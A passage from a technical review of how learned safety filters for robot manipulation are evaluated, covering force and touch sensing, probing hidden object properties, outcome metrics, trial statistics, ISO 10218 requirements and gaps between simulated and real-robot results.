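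The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on normal and on abnormal periods) was 0.765 with force data and 0.665 without it. On five tasks left out of the main training, for which the monitor was then given only ten recordings each, it was 0.710 with force data and 0.648 without. In the familiar tasks, the full monitor gave a sustained warning before 46% of the problems, typically about 0.9 seconds ahead.

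The team also used the monitor to control a real arm. The π0.5 policy proposed eight motions at a time, and the arm executed the one with the lowest predicted risk. Over 540 trials for each method, task success rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. Wiping improved from 46.7% to 66.7%, but insertion didn't improve. The team compared this method with the unassisted policy rather than with a monitor that lacked force data, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the force sensor. The arm always executed one of the eight proposals, even if all of them looked risky.

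Touch sensing has a less consistent record. *TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, found that they helped mainly because vision alone couldn't determine an object's mass, which agrees with the rice test. However, the policy with one of the sensors did worse than the vision-only policy, partly because it hit the table. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), two policies with a GelSight fingertip sensor were not meaningfully better than their vision-only versions in success, contact force or speed. The sensor covered only the inner surface of the fingertip, and some important contacts happened elsewhere. The policies also reacted to incidental touch signals.

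These mixed results come from policies that use touch to perform a task, which is harder than using it to answer a single safety question. In the rice test, the bottle always pressed on the sensor, and the only question was whether it was heavy. An engineer choosing a sensor for a filter should therefore check that the hazard affects the part of the robot where the sensor is mounted.

Microphones are even cheaper. In *MicCheck* (2025), a robot with an ordinary clip-on microphone shakes a plastic bottle cap and listens for a metal screw inside. It sorted the cap correctly in 70% of trials with a screw and 60% of trials without one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this is weak evidence for a safety filter, though some errors may have come from handling the cap.

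### Could a longer video history replace the sensor?

A robot can estimate some hidden quantities from earlier camera images. For example, if the images show when a pan was placed on a hotplate, the robot can estimate the pan's temperature from the time since then.

Ordinary policies are poor at judging elapsed time. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, give the example of steeping tea, where the scene hardly changes but the right action switches from waiting to lifting the infuser. They built a memory that advances by the measured time between images instead of by one step per image. In a simulated task, an arm had to hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds. A diffusion policy with a short image history never succeeded, while the same policy with the timed memory succeeded in 88% of trials. When images arrived half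 as often, it succeeded in 95% of trials, but this fell to 0.7% when the memory was still given the original interval between images.

No one has yet tested such a memory on the wax task. The temperature also depends on the hotplate's setting, the amount of wax and its starting temperature, so a clock alone would give only an estimate. The colour-only wax model already had a memory that carried information between steps, but that was not enough. It did better after it learned from thermal recordings how heat builds up. After five steps of history, the share of safe states it labelled unsafe fell from 15% to 9%.

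In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues respond to the work of Kim and colleagues by asking when history can help. They argue that an information score leaves out how the hidden quantity changes over time. In their simplest example, a visible quantity z changes at the rate

dz/dt = u + c · x

where u is the robot's action, x is the hidden quantity and c is the strength of its effect on what the robot sees. If c isn't zero, the robot can calculate x = (dz/dt − u) / c from its recent observations. A small c makes the calculation fragile. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 in x.

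If c is zero, no length of history reveals x, as with the cart whose position the encoder left out. A fixed safety margin can still cover x if x settles on its own, but not if x grows without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows.

Wax is one of the more favourable cases because two pans that start at different temperatures on the same hotplate approach the same final temperature, so an error in the assumed starting temperature matters less over time. The rice is less favourable because the amount in a closed bottle stays constant and has almost no visible effect until the bottle tips. A video history would help only if it went back to when someone filled the bottle.

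### Testing the object before acting

A robot can also test for a hidden property by acting on the object. Yuan and Holladay's *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) presents a planner that inserts such tests where the task needs them. For example, if a robot must put all the empty containers on a mat, the planner first assumes that each one is empty. The robot lifts a container and compares its measured mass with the expected mass. If the container isn't empty, the planner adds a step to pour out the contents and keeps as much of the old plan as it can.

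In simulation, the robot completed this task in 20 of 20 trials with three containers and in 19 of 20 with six. The team didn't try the container test on a real arm, but they used one to demonstrate two other tests: pushing an object to find out whether it moves, and drawing a line to find out whether a pen has ink. The pen test uses only a camera, because a pen with ink leaves a visible mark. The planner assumes that one test always gives the right answer, which is optimistic for a noisy weight reading.

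The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that a probing action can damage an object or cause a change that the robot can't undo. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) criticises earlier methods that learn hidden properties through contact without considering whether the contact is safe. In one example from *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the robot lifted an object, and the model then loosened the grip to judge how hard the object was. The object began to slip, and the robot had to tighten its grip again before it could finish the test.

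A safety filter would therefore have to check the robot's tests for hazards as well as the task itself. For the opaque bottle, weighing is the safest test and takes the least extra effort, because the arm has to lift the bottle before pouring and can weigh it while it is still upright. A small trial tilt would need only a camera, but if the bottle is full, the camera would show this only after rice had spilled onto the table.

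## How success is counted when a filter intervenes

A filter could bring the failure rate to zero by stopping the arm in every trial, because a robot that doesn't move doesn't spill anything. Another filter could reach zero while the robot finishes every task, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish the two filters.

*SPECOLA* (2026) summarises the argument of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who object to using task success rate as the only criterion because it gives little information about how well the robot moved or how it failed. *SafeStage* (2026) therefore pairs the success rate with the rate of safety violations. A low violation rate can also mislead on its own, because a policy may break few safety rules by rarely acting or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task.

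### Four outcomes

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for safety in robot manipulation, sorts every trial into four classes by whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule. It keeps stalls and safe successes as they are, but splits safety failures by whether the robot still finished the task.

Park and colleagues report task success, collisions and safe success for their simulated tests of KNOWS, the filter that finds obstacles through the policy's attention. These three rates determine the rates of all four classes, which the table gives for the long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path.

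| Filter | Finished, no collision | Finished after a collision | Collision, not finished | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.5% | 32.5% | 51% | 2% |
| fixed at the start | 42.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| KNOWS | 24% | 11% | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The filter with obstacle positions fixed at the start cut collisions from 83.5% to 14% of runs, while task success stayed level, at 47% without the filter and 48% with it. These two rates don't count stalls, which the four classes record separately. Stalls rose from 2% to 43.5%, and more of the avoided collisions became stalls than safe successes.

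Task success alone can be even more misleading. In another group of tasks, with moving obstacles, the unfiltered robot finished 79% of its runs and hit something in 90%. It finished only 9% of its runs without a collision.

Safe success is the best single measure of the three, but it treats a stall and a failure as equally bad. In the candy-bag trials by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, it was 38% both without a filter and with a switching filter, but the remaining trials were all spills without the filter and all stalls with it. Choosing between them requires deciding how much worse a spill is than a stall. In the table above, KNOWS's stall rate was 7 percentage points lower than the fixed filter's, but its collision rate was 25.5 points higher. KNOWS would be the better choice only for a user who considers a stall more than 3.6 times as bad as a collision.

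### Severity, overrides and the size of corrections

Losing one Skittle and emptying the bag both count as one failure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also plotted, for each percentage p, the number of runs that spilled at least p% of the bag. Unlike an average, this curve shows how the losses are spread across runs. Their filtered weak policy lost about 2% of the bag per run on average, nearly all of it in a single run. Fifteen runs that each lost 2% would have the same average, but the robot would be spilling a little every time. The percentage spilled also doesn't account for what was spilled or where it landed.

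The share of steps overridden measures how often a filter interferes, but it depends on the type of filter. A switching filter replaces a few actions completely. The correction network that Chuang and colleagues put on their robot hand adjusts nearly every action, so its share would be close to 100%. Yet its corrections averaged 7% to 15% of the largest allowed action, depending on the object. The share can also rise when a run stalls, because the filter may keep overriding the policy until time runs out.

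The average size of the correction avoids the first problem, but a small correction isn't necessarily a good one. With the wrist camera, the hand's filter made an average correction of 6.6% for both the knife and the wineglass, but it prevented 18 of 22 drops with the knife and only 11 of 51 with the wineglass.

A simulated comparison with the rubber duck supports this. A switching filter changed the actions by 16.5% on average and the correction network by 15.3%. The hand reached 79% of its goals and dropped the duck in 8.2% of them with the switching filter, compared with 91% and 4.5% with the correction network. The corrections were nearly the same size, so the difference in results must come from their timing and direction, which the averages don't measure.

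### Failures per goal and per hour

A failure count means little unless we know how much work was attempted. In the in-hand study, each combination of policy and filter attempted 1,200 ten-second goals, or 3.3 hours in total, so the drops convert to rates as follows.

| Base policy | Filter | Drops | Per 100 goals attempted | Per 100 goals reached | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| motion capture | none | 16 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
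| motion capture | correction | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| depth camera | none | 88 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 26 |
| depth camera | correction | 46 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 14 |

All three rates improve by a similar amount here because the hand reached nearly as many goals with the filter as without it. They would differ for a filter that kept the hand still, since a motionless hand can go for hours without dropping anything. Dividing by the goals reached prevents such a filter from scoring well.

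*SafeManip* (2026) instead divides violations by the number of times a safety rule came into play, so a policy that never gets near a glass earns no credit for not breaking it. In its simulated tests, successful runs still violated a rule in 0.7% to 4.1% of these opportunities. Runs that failed at the task carried about 1.7 to 7 times as much risk per opportunity.

The time to the first failure has a different weakness when it is capped. Chuang and colleagues capped it at 500 seconds, the length of a run, so a run that would have lasted an hour counts the same as one that would have lasted 501 seconds. With motion capture, the filter raised the average from 334 to 465 seconds, a gain of 39%. Dividing the total running time by the number of drops instead gives 750 seconds per drop without the filter and 3,000 with it, so the cap hides most of the improvement.

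A slow start can also make a robot look safer by this measure, because any failure comes later. *MANIGUARD* therefore measures time from when the robot first engages with the task.

### Counting rules that change the result

The first candy-bag study counted 15 grasps per policy and left out the attempts that missed. This makes the spill counts easier to compare, since a gripper that misses the bag can't lift and spill it. But a filter may cause misses by pushing the gripper off course, and the published counts would look the same even if the filtered policy had needed 40 attempts to make 15 grasps and the unfiltered one 16.

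Excluding a trial is less of a concern when the cause is unrelated to the filter. For example, when the robot hand lost its connection, Chuang and colleagues reset it and repeated the goal without counting the interrupted attempt.

Kim and colleagues ended each rice trial at the shield's first intervention. This is a sound way to measure how often a shield approves a pour that spills, but it can't record a spill after the intervention, including one caused by the halt, or show whether the robot could have finished the job. The colour-only shield stopped 43 of 50 pours from a full bottle, where stopping was right, and 41 of 50 from an empty one, where it was unnecessary.

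The two halves of that experiment also used different criteria for a pour. A full bottle had to lose more than five grains, while an empty one had to tilt more than 23°, which is close to the tilt in the trials that spilled. A full bottle that tilted that far but lost only four grains would not have counted as a pour.

Replaying a recorded motion removes the policy's variation, but the test is informative only if the motion is also dangerous under the new conditions. In the test with unfamiliar candy, the lack of a reported spill from the M&M's Peanut Butter bag may be luck, or the replayed lift may be harmless with that bag. Only a replay with the filter switched off could show which, and the study describes only filtered replays for the new bags. The LatentCBF study included this control in its replay test.

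Replays allow a direct comparison of two filters on identical motions. In the block-tower test, 41 of 50 replays ended in a collapse with the plain latent filter and 4 with UNISafe. At least 37 recordings therefore ended in a collapse with the plain filter but not with UNISafe.

The choice of starting positions may affect a published percentage more than anything else. The LatentCBF study gave equal weight to unsafe, safe and mixed starts. This is an efficient way to compare filters, because hardly any trials would show a difference if the policy rarely led to unsafe situations. But the averages describe only that mix of starts.

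Suppose that in a real kitchen only 5% of starts resembled the unsafe position, 5% the mixed one and 90% the safe one. With the measured rates for each position, safe success would be:

| Mix of starting positions | No filter | Switching filter | LatentCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third each, as tested | 38% | 38% | 80% |
| 5% unsafe, 5% mixed, 90% safe | 91% | 91% | 97% |

LatentCBF is still the best of the three, but its lead shrinks from 42 percentage points to 6. The unfiltered spill rate falls from 62% to 9%. Neither mix of positions is correct. Readers can make this adjustment only because the team published the results for each position.

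### What a row of safe trials can show

None of the 60 trials with LatentCBF ended in a spill. That does not mean the true spill rate is zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 trials, 3/n is a good approximation.

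| Trials without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Of the 60 trials without a spill, 20 began from the position where the policy never spilled even without a filter. Those 20 show that the filter does no harm there, but they provide almost no evidence that it prevents spills. The upper bound on the spill rate is 5% if all 60 trials are counted and about 7% if only the other 40 are. For any single starting position, it is 14%.

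The bound also depends on how it is calculated. The table gives one-sided bounds. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a two-sided lower bound of 83.2%, which allows a failure rate of up to 17%. Kim and colleagues used another common formula, the Wilson interval with a correction for small samples, which allows up to 20%. All three methods are reasonable, so a study should name the one it used.

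A more serious problem is that 20 trials from one starting position are close to repeats of the same experiment. The study tested only three positions, a small sample for estimating what share of all possible starting positions are safe with the filter. Even if the filter worked perfectly from all three and they had been chosen at random, the result would still be compatible with spills from as many as 63% of all positions. They weren't chosen at random, so even that bound doesn't strictly apply.

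*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory tasks, raises the same issue for long runs. One job leaves the scene in a state that affects the next, so evaluators should treat the whole run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs. Otherwise they will underestimate the uncertainty.

### Comparing two failure counts

In the first candy-bag study, the weak policy spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the filter made no difference. In that case, the 15 spills were equally likely to fall in any 15 of the 30 trials, and the chance that at most four fell in the filtered group is 1.3%. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this to 2.7%, so p is about 0.03.

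This is fair evidence that the filter helped, but one more spill in the filtered trials would have raised p to 0.07, above the customary limit of 0.05. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the published reduction of 64% has an approximate 95% interval from 11% to 85%.

In the in-hand study, the number of drops fell from 16 to 4, with 1,200 goals in each condition, which gives p of about 0.01. This is stronger evidence despite the small counts, and drops became rarer for each of the four objects. However, the test assumes that goals are independent, and these came in runs of 50 with the same object and wrist orientation. If drops tended to occur in pairs, the evidence would be about as strong as 8 drops against 2, for which p is 0.11.

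With the depth camera, the wineglass results need a separate test from those for the other three objects. With the filter, drops of those three objects decreased from 37 to 6, which chance can't plausibly explain. Wineglass drops decreased from 51 to 40, and a gap of that size would appear about one time in four if the filter did nothing.

Two filters with equal counts may still have different true rates. Kim and colleagues' two rice shields each allowed 7 of 50 full-bottle pours, but these data are consistent with a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between their true rates. With the empty bottle, one shield allowed 9 pours and the other 30, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

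Most robot studies are too small to detect modest improvements. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), manipulation studies usually run 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences below 10 points. *Physical AI* calculates that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

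Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a case where a gap that took 80 trials to establish with yes/no outcomes took 18 with a continuous score. For spills, the natural score is the share of the contents lost, though studies that use it still need to report the number of spills.

### What machine-safety standards ask for

Existing factory rules for controls that protect people from robots state failure rates per hour. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and became a harmonised standard in the European Union in September 2026. A manufacturer who follows it can therefore presume that the robot meets the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Directive.

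The standard deals with *safety functions*, such as a stop that triggers when somebody enters the robot's cell. Each function needs a *performance level*, a grade from a to e defined in a separate standard, ISO 13849-1. The grade limits the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning a fault that would keep the function from working when needed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d as the default for a protective stop and for limiting the robot's speed, and level c for the emergency stop. Designers may choose another level after a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only level b.

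KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives a number. One way to meet the new edition's minimum requirement is to keep the probability of a dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 2.3 million hours. The calculation for trials also works for hours. To show such a rate by testing, with 95% confidence, a robot would have to run without a failure for

3 / (4.43 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 6.8 million hours

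That is about 770 years for one robot, or nine months of continuous running for a thousand robots. The whole in-hand study covered 13.3 hours. Even with no drops, it would only have shown that the rate was below about 0.23 drops per hour, which is half a million times the limit. With the best combination in the study, motion capture and the filter, the hand dropped 1.2 objects per hour.

The drop rate and the failure rate of a protective stop measure different things. Every drop counts as a failure, even though a dropped rubber duck injures nobody. A failed stop might injure someone, but only if that person is in danger before a technician repairs it. Engineers calculate the stop's failure rate from data about its parts and from how its circuits back each other up, rather than by testing it for 770 years.

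This calculation can't replace trials for a learned filter. The filter's computer can work perfectly while the filter misjudges a glass that looks different from those in its training data, and tables of component failures don't include that kind of mistake. The share of failures the filter misses also matters. With motion capture, the hand's filter failed to prevent about a quarter of the drops. A system whose protective function missed that share of dangerous events would stay within the limit only if the base policy caused no more than one such event in about 560,000 hours.

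The standards also cover only some manipulation failures. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the series applies to workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. It does not cover household products or service robots that the public can reach, so a robot that carries coffee in a home kitchen falls outside it.

In factories, the best-covered failure is a collision with a person. IBF Solutions describes limits on force and pressure, and treats contact that clamps a body part separately from contact that pushes it away. Another permitted approach monitors the robot's speed and its distance from people. PACS, the filter that brakes along the planned path, is based on similar reasoning.

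The standards also partly cover dropped objects. A normal stop, such as the one at the end of a shift, should not release the load unintentionally. The topics in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* include holding position, loss of power, temperature and fire, and hazardous substances, so a falling engine part or a splash of acid belongs in the risk assessment if it can hurt an operator. Spilled candy or a toppled stack of blocks is a production problem if nobody is at risk, and the standard sets no failure rate for it.

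### What a study should report

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a reference protocol for evaluating robot policies. The team writes down the success criteria before the first run, and someone who didn't write them scores the results. The team uses image overlays to place objects in the same positions for every policy, alternates the policies within one session without revealing which one is running, and reports counts instead of percentages. The protocol sets no minimum number of trials, and the review uses the protocol's own example to show why that is a gap. With 20 trials per policy and an 18-point lead, there is still a more than one in ten chance that the leading policy is the worse one.

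A filter study needs a few additions, because the filter changes how trials unfold and when they end. A minimal report would include:

- the number of trials in each of the four outcome classes, with and without the filter, for every starting condition separately
- the exact definition of a failure, and how severe each failure was
- every attempt left out of the count, with the reason
- the rule for ending a trial, and whether the robot continued after the filter intervened
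- whether the base policy ran live or the team replayed a recording, with unfiltered replays under the same conditions
- how the team chose the starting conditions, and how often they are likely to occur in use
- the share of steps overridden and the average correction, with a note on whether the average includes unchanged steps
- the total number of goals and hours, and which trials share a run, an object or a setup
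- a confidence interval for each failure rate, including those with zero failures, and the method used to calculate it

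## How results change from simulation to real robots

Several of the filters described so far have both simulated and hardware results. The difference between the two shows the effect of moving to a real robot only if the same trained filter ran in both places. Some teams retrain the filter on recordings from the real robot, so the comparison tests the method rather than one particular filter. Others also change the task, and then the two results can't be compared.

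The table sorts the published pairs this way. Each cell gives the failure rate without the filter and then with it, unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Simulation | Hardware | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, motion capture | drops: 6.4% → 3.0% of goals | drops: 1.3% → 0.3% of goals | same filter |
| Chuang and colleagues, camera | drops: 6.4% → 3.2% of goals | drops: 7.3% → 3.8% of goals | same filter |
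| Shan and colleagues | hazards: 27% → 11% | staged hazards: 72% → 10% | filter adapted with 258 real examples |
| Seo and colleagues, plain latent filter → UNISafe | stack of three blocks: 30% → 20% | replays on a block tower: 82% → 8% | method retrained, similar task |
| Seo and Bajcsy | sliding a block: 54% → 19% | sliding a fried egg: 44% → 13% | method retrained, similar task |
| Nakamura and colleagues | toppled blocks: 36% → 20% | spilled candy: 73% → 27% | different tasks |
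| Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues | car collisions: 59% → 0% | spilled candy: 62% → 0% | different tasks |

### Why the candy-bag gain looks larger on hardware

Nakamura and colleagues' filter reduced failures by 44% in the simulated block task and by 64% in the real task with a bag of candy. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show that the filter works better on a real robot.

The base policies failed in very different ways. In simulation, the policy had been penalised for toppling blocks during training, so its remaining failures came from working in a tight space. On hardware, the weak policy repeatedly made one gross mistake, and the filter's training recordings included 150 spills. A filter that prevented 90% of gross mistakes and 30% of subtle ones would prevent 78% of all failures if four-fifths of the policy's failures were gross, but 42% if four-fifths were subtle.

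The two filters also have little in common beyond the method. The simulated one uses a latent state of 544 numbers, while the hardware one uses a different kind of world model whose latent state has nearly 200,000. The difference between 44% and 64% may itself be due to chance. If both filters cut failures by the same proportion, tests of this size (50 simulated runs and 15 real ones per condition) would show a gap at least this large almost half the time.

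### One filter on a simulated and a real hand

Chuang and colleagues trained the policies and filters for their robot hand entirely in simulation and ran them on the real hand without further training. They put much of their effort into making the simulated hand behave like the real one.

- *Motors.* Simulations often treat a motor as a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target. The team instead mounted one motor on a test bench, recorded it swinging different weights 240 times, and fitted a model that includes friction and the supply voltage. All 16 joints use the same type of motor, so one model served for the whole hand.
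- *Delays.* The team sent the same 30-second oscillating command to the real and the simulated hand, then shifted the recordings in time until they matched. A joint reading lagged the command by 17.5 milliseconds and a depth image by 75. With the motor model and these delays, the simulated joints followed the real ones with a typical error of 0.45°. Without the delays the error was 1.14°.
- *Depth images.* The neural network that computes depth from the stereo images gives a cleaner result than the camera's own depth output. In simulation, the team added jitter, missing pixels and thin false objects to the images, and moved the camera by up to 3 mm.

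Measurements like these are never exact, so the team also varied the simulation from trial to trial. Image delays ranged from 0 to 100 milliseconds, fingertip friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and the wineglass's mass from 30 to 90 grams, and each motor missed 3% of its commands. If the real values lie inside these ranges, the hand's training covered similar conditions. The team didn't test the real hand with any of these steps left out, so it's unknown how much each one helped.

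The next table shows how the filter's setting changed the simulated results. A lower correction penalty w makes the filter intervene more. Each cell gives the share of goals reached and the share that ended in a drop. The simulated figures are averages over the four objects, with 51,200 goals for each.

| Filter | Motion capture, simulated | Motion capture, real | Camera, simulated | Camera, real |
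|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.3% / 6.4% | 95.2% / 1.3% | 88.5% / 6.4% | 71.8% / 7.3% |
| w = 2 | 94.0% / 4.0% | not tested | 88.7% / 4.4% | not tested |
| w = 1.5 | 93.9% / 3.8% | not tested | 88.6% / 4.0% | not tested |
| w = 1 | 93.8% / 3.4% | not tested | 88.2% / 3.7% | not tested |
| w = 0.5 | 93.6% / 3.0% | 91.5% / 0.3% | 86.9% / 3.2% | 66.7% / 3.8% |
| w = 0 | 88.0% / 2.3% | not tested | 79.2% / 2.6% | not tested |

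At w = 0, nearly all of the lost goals involved the rubber duck. The hand reached only 70% of the duck's goals with motion capture and 52% with the camera. The team chose w = 0.5 for the real hand because it prevented most of the drops that w = 0 prevented while losing far fewer goals.

With motion capture, the real hand dropped objects less often than the simulated one. One likely reason is that the team made the simulation harder than reality by adding random pushes and lost commands. The tests also differed in that the simulated hand could be at any angle, while the real one used six fixed angles.

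With motion capture, the filter slightly raised the share of goals reached in simulation but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the real hand. A drop usually makes the robot miss a goal, so preventing drops lets it reach more of them. In simulation there were many drops to prevent, but on the real hand there were so few that the filter's corrections lost more goals than preventing drops saved.

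With the camera, the average drop rates are close, at 6.4% in simulation and 7.3% on the real hand, but only because differences between objects cancel out. The wineglass fell in 17% of real goals and 4.4% of simulated ones, while the lightbulb fell in 1% of real goals and 6.4% of simulated ones. The simulation did predict that the filter would be weak with the wineglass. With the camera, the filter prevented about a fifth of the wineglass drops in both settings, a far smaller share than for the duck.

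### What causes a gap, and how to recognise it

When *camera errors* cause the gap between simulation and the real robot, the gap disappears if the robot gets exact positions. On the real hand, the camera policy reached 54% of the knife goals and 50% of the wineglass goals, compared with 90% and 84% in simulation. The motion-capture policy did about as well as in simulation or better, so the simulated motors and contacts must have been adequate. Chuang and colleagues also found that the camera policy made orientation errors above 45° with both objects in more than a fifth of real steps, compared with 5% of simulated steps with the knife and 0.1% with the wineglass.

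*Contact dynamics* can cause results to differ between simulation and real robots even when perception is good, mainly in tasks where objects push against each other. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares policies on a small robot arm and in a simulated copy of its tasks. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts and in three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place.

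Simulated contact can also make a filter look worse than it is. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm, tested in a simulator that recorded a collision whenever the objects' simplified outlines touched. Real penetration occurred in 89% of the recorded collisions without the filter but only 41% with it, so the raw counts understate the benefit. The team relied on hardware trials to show that the filter is practical.

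With *delay*, the real motion matches the simulated motion but lags behind it. Delay matters more the faster the robot moves. A finger joint of the robot hand can turn at up to 1.8 radians per second, so it may have turned almost 8° by the time an image reaches the policy.

*Hidden contents* make trials that look identical end differently, as with the opaque bottle. The simulated manipulation tests left them out.

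A filter that pushes the base policy into unfamiliar positions reduces failures but increases stalls. LatentCBF, the barrier filter for the candy bag, sometimes caused stalls in this way on the real arm, but the team didn't count stalls in its simulated car test. That difference in measurement can look like a gap between simulation and hardware. Seo and colleagues counted stalls in simulation and found the same effect with a diffusion policy.

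### Filters trained on real recordings

The candy-bag filters never used a simulator, so inaccurate simulated friction or lighting can't affect them. They have a coverage gap instead, because the world model learns only from what the recordings contain. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly trained filter would offer assurance only with respect to the data behind its world model and failure classifier.

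The two gaps need different fixes. An engineer can cover a heavier wineglass in simulation by widening the range of simulated weights, but covering a stiffer candy bag with recordings means buying the bags and spilling more candy. The datasets also differ greatly in size. The hand's filter trained on roughly 15 months of simulated motion, while UNISafe's world model for the block tower learned from 720 recordings.

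Recordings of real objects capture effects that nobody thought to model, such as the way Skittles jam in a soft bag. For such hazards, more varied recordings are probably easier to get than an accurate simulator. For rigid objects in a robot hand, simulation has worked well, at least when the robot knows where the object is.

With a coverage gap, results are good on familiar objects and poor on new ones, as with the M&M's. The gap can also make a filter too cautious, as in the simulated car test whose recordings contained no right turns.

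### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Researchers would like to do most of their testing of robot policies in simulation, so several teams have compared simulated scores with real ones, usually using the *correlation coefficient* r. It is 1 when real scores plotted against simulated scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. A high r means that better simulated scores tend to go with better real ones, but the two sets of scores can still be far apart.

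*SimFoundry* (2026) is an extreme case. In its dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials but only 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation (r) between real and simulated success rates was still 0.88, and it was 0.92 in a marker-storing task. But with only three policies, unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.88 or stronger, positive or negative, about 30% of the time.

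Whether simulation overestimates or underestimates real performance also varies. In *GSWorld* (2025), which renders photorealistic scenes, two policies had average success rates of 41% and 43.5% in simulation and 50% and 55% on the real robot. In *SO-101 Bench*, every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation. The paper also paired simulated and real episodes, and their outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the policy. Of the pairs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot.

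Simulation predicts real-robot results less well for precise tasks. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.96 for general manipulation tasks, which falls to 0.74 when three precision tasks are included. Simulation can still predict results well for tasks with soft objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 after many simulated episodes.

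A learned model can also replace the simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting arrangements each, and found strong positive correlations between results in the model and on real robots. The comparison included half-trained versions of the policies, which widens the range of scores and makes a high correlation easier to reach.

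These figures all measure task success. *MANIGUARD*, a manipulation benchmark that scores safety separately, compared matched trials in simulation and on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The high correlation for safe success is weak evidence that simulation predicts safety, because safe success mostly follows task success. In simulation, 79% to 94% of each trained policy's successful runs were also safe.

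The in-hand study had similar results. Across its eight unfiltered combinations of object and sensor, the share of goals reached in simulation and the share reached on the real robot have a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation for drop rates is about −0.3, but eight points are too few to distinguish that from no relationship. Whether an object falls may depend on small details of contact that barely affect whether the robot reaches its goal.

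None of these correlations covers a policy running behind a safety filter. *MANIGUARD*'s monitor only observes, and the policies in the other comparisons ran without a filter. *OopsieVerse* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It used simulated damage signals to train policies that shelve a cereal box and pour water, then ran them on a real arm. It reports improved safety on hardware, but it judged safety only by visible damage, such as water on a laptop, and no filter ran during the trials.

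Even a good correlation between simulated and real scores across policies would not be enough to estimate a filter's benefit reliably. The benefit is the difference between the scores with and without the filter, so simulation error cancels only if it is the same in both. Suppose a filter raises simulated success by 20 percentage points. If simulation overstates the unfiltered policy's success by 9 points and the filtered policy's by 31, the smallest and largest overstatements in *SO-101 Bench*, real success would fall by 2 points.

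### Outside the laboratory

None of the studies described here reports a failure rate for a learned visual filter in regular use in a home, shop or factory. Their hardware trials were supervised. Chuang and colleagues ran their robot hand for a total of 15.6 hours, including the tests with harder goals and a spinning lightbulb, and put the object back after every drop.

The survey by Kim, Park and colleagues, which covers research on long manipulation tasks up to April 2026, doesn't fill this gap. It finds weak formal support for contact-heavy tasks and a shortage of safety benchmarks for manipulation, and it lists safety evidence that carries over from simulation to reality as a direction for future work. The survey searched research databases and publishers' pages, not company reports or incident records, so a company may have measured or even published such a rate without the survey including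 it.

Incident records alone aren't enough to calculate an accident rate, because they usually leave out the hours that robots ran without an accident. They also omit spills that a filter prevented. Records would need to include running time, interventions and stalls, which laboratory studies have only recently begun to report together.
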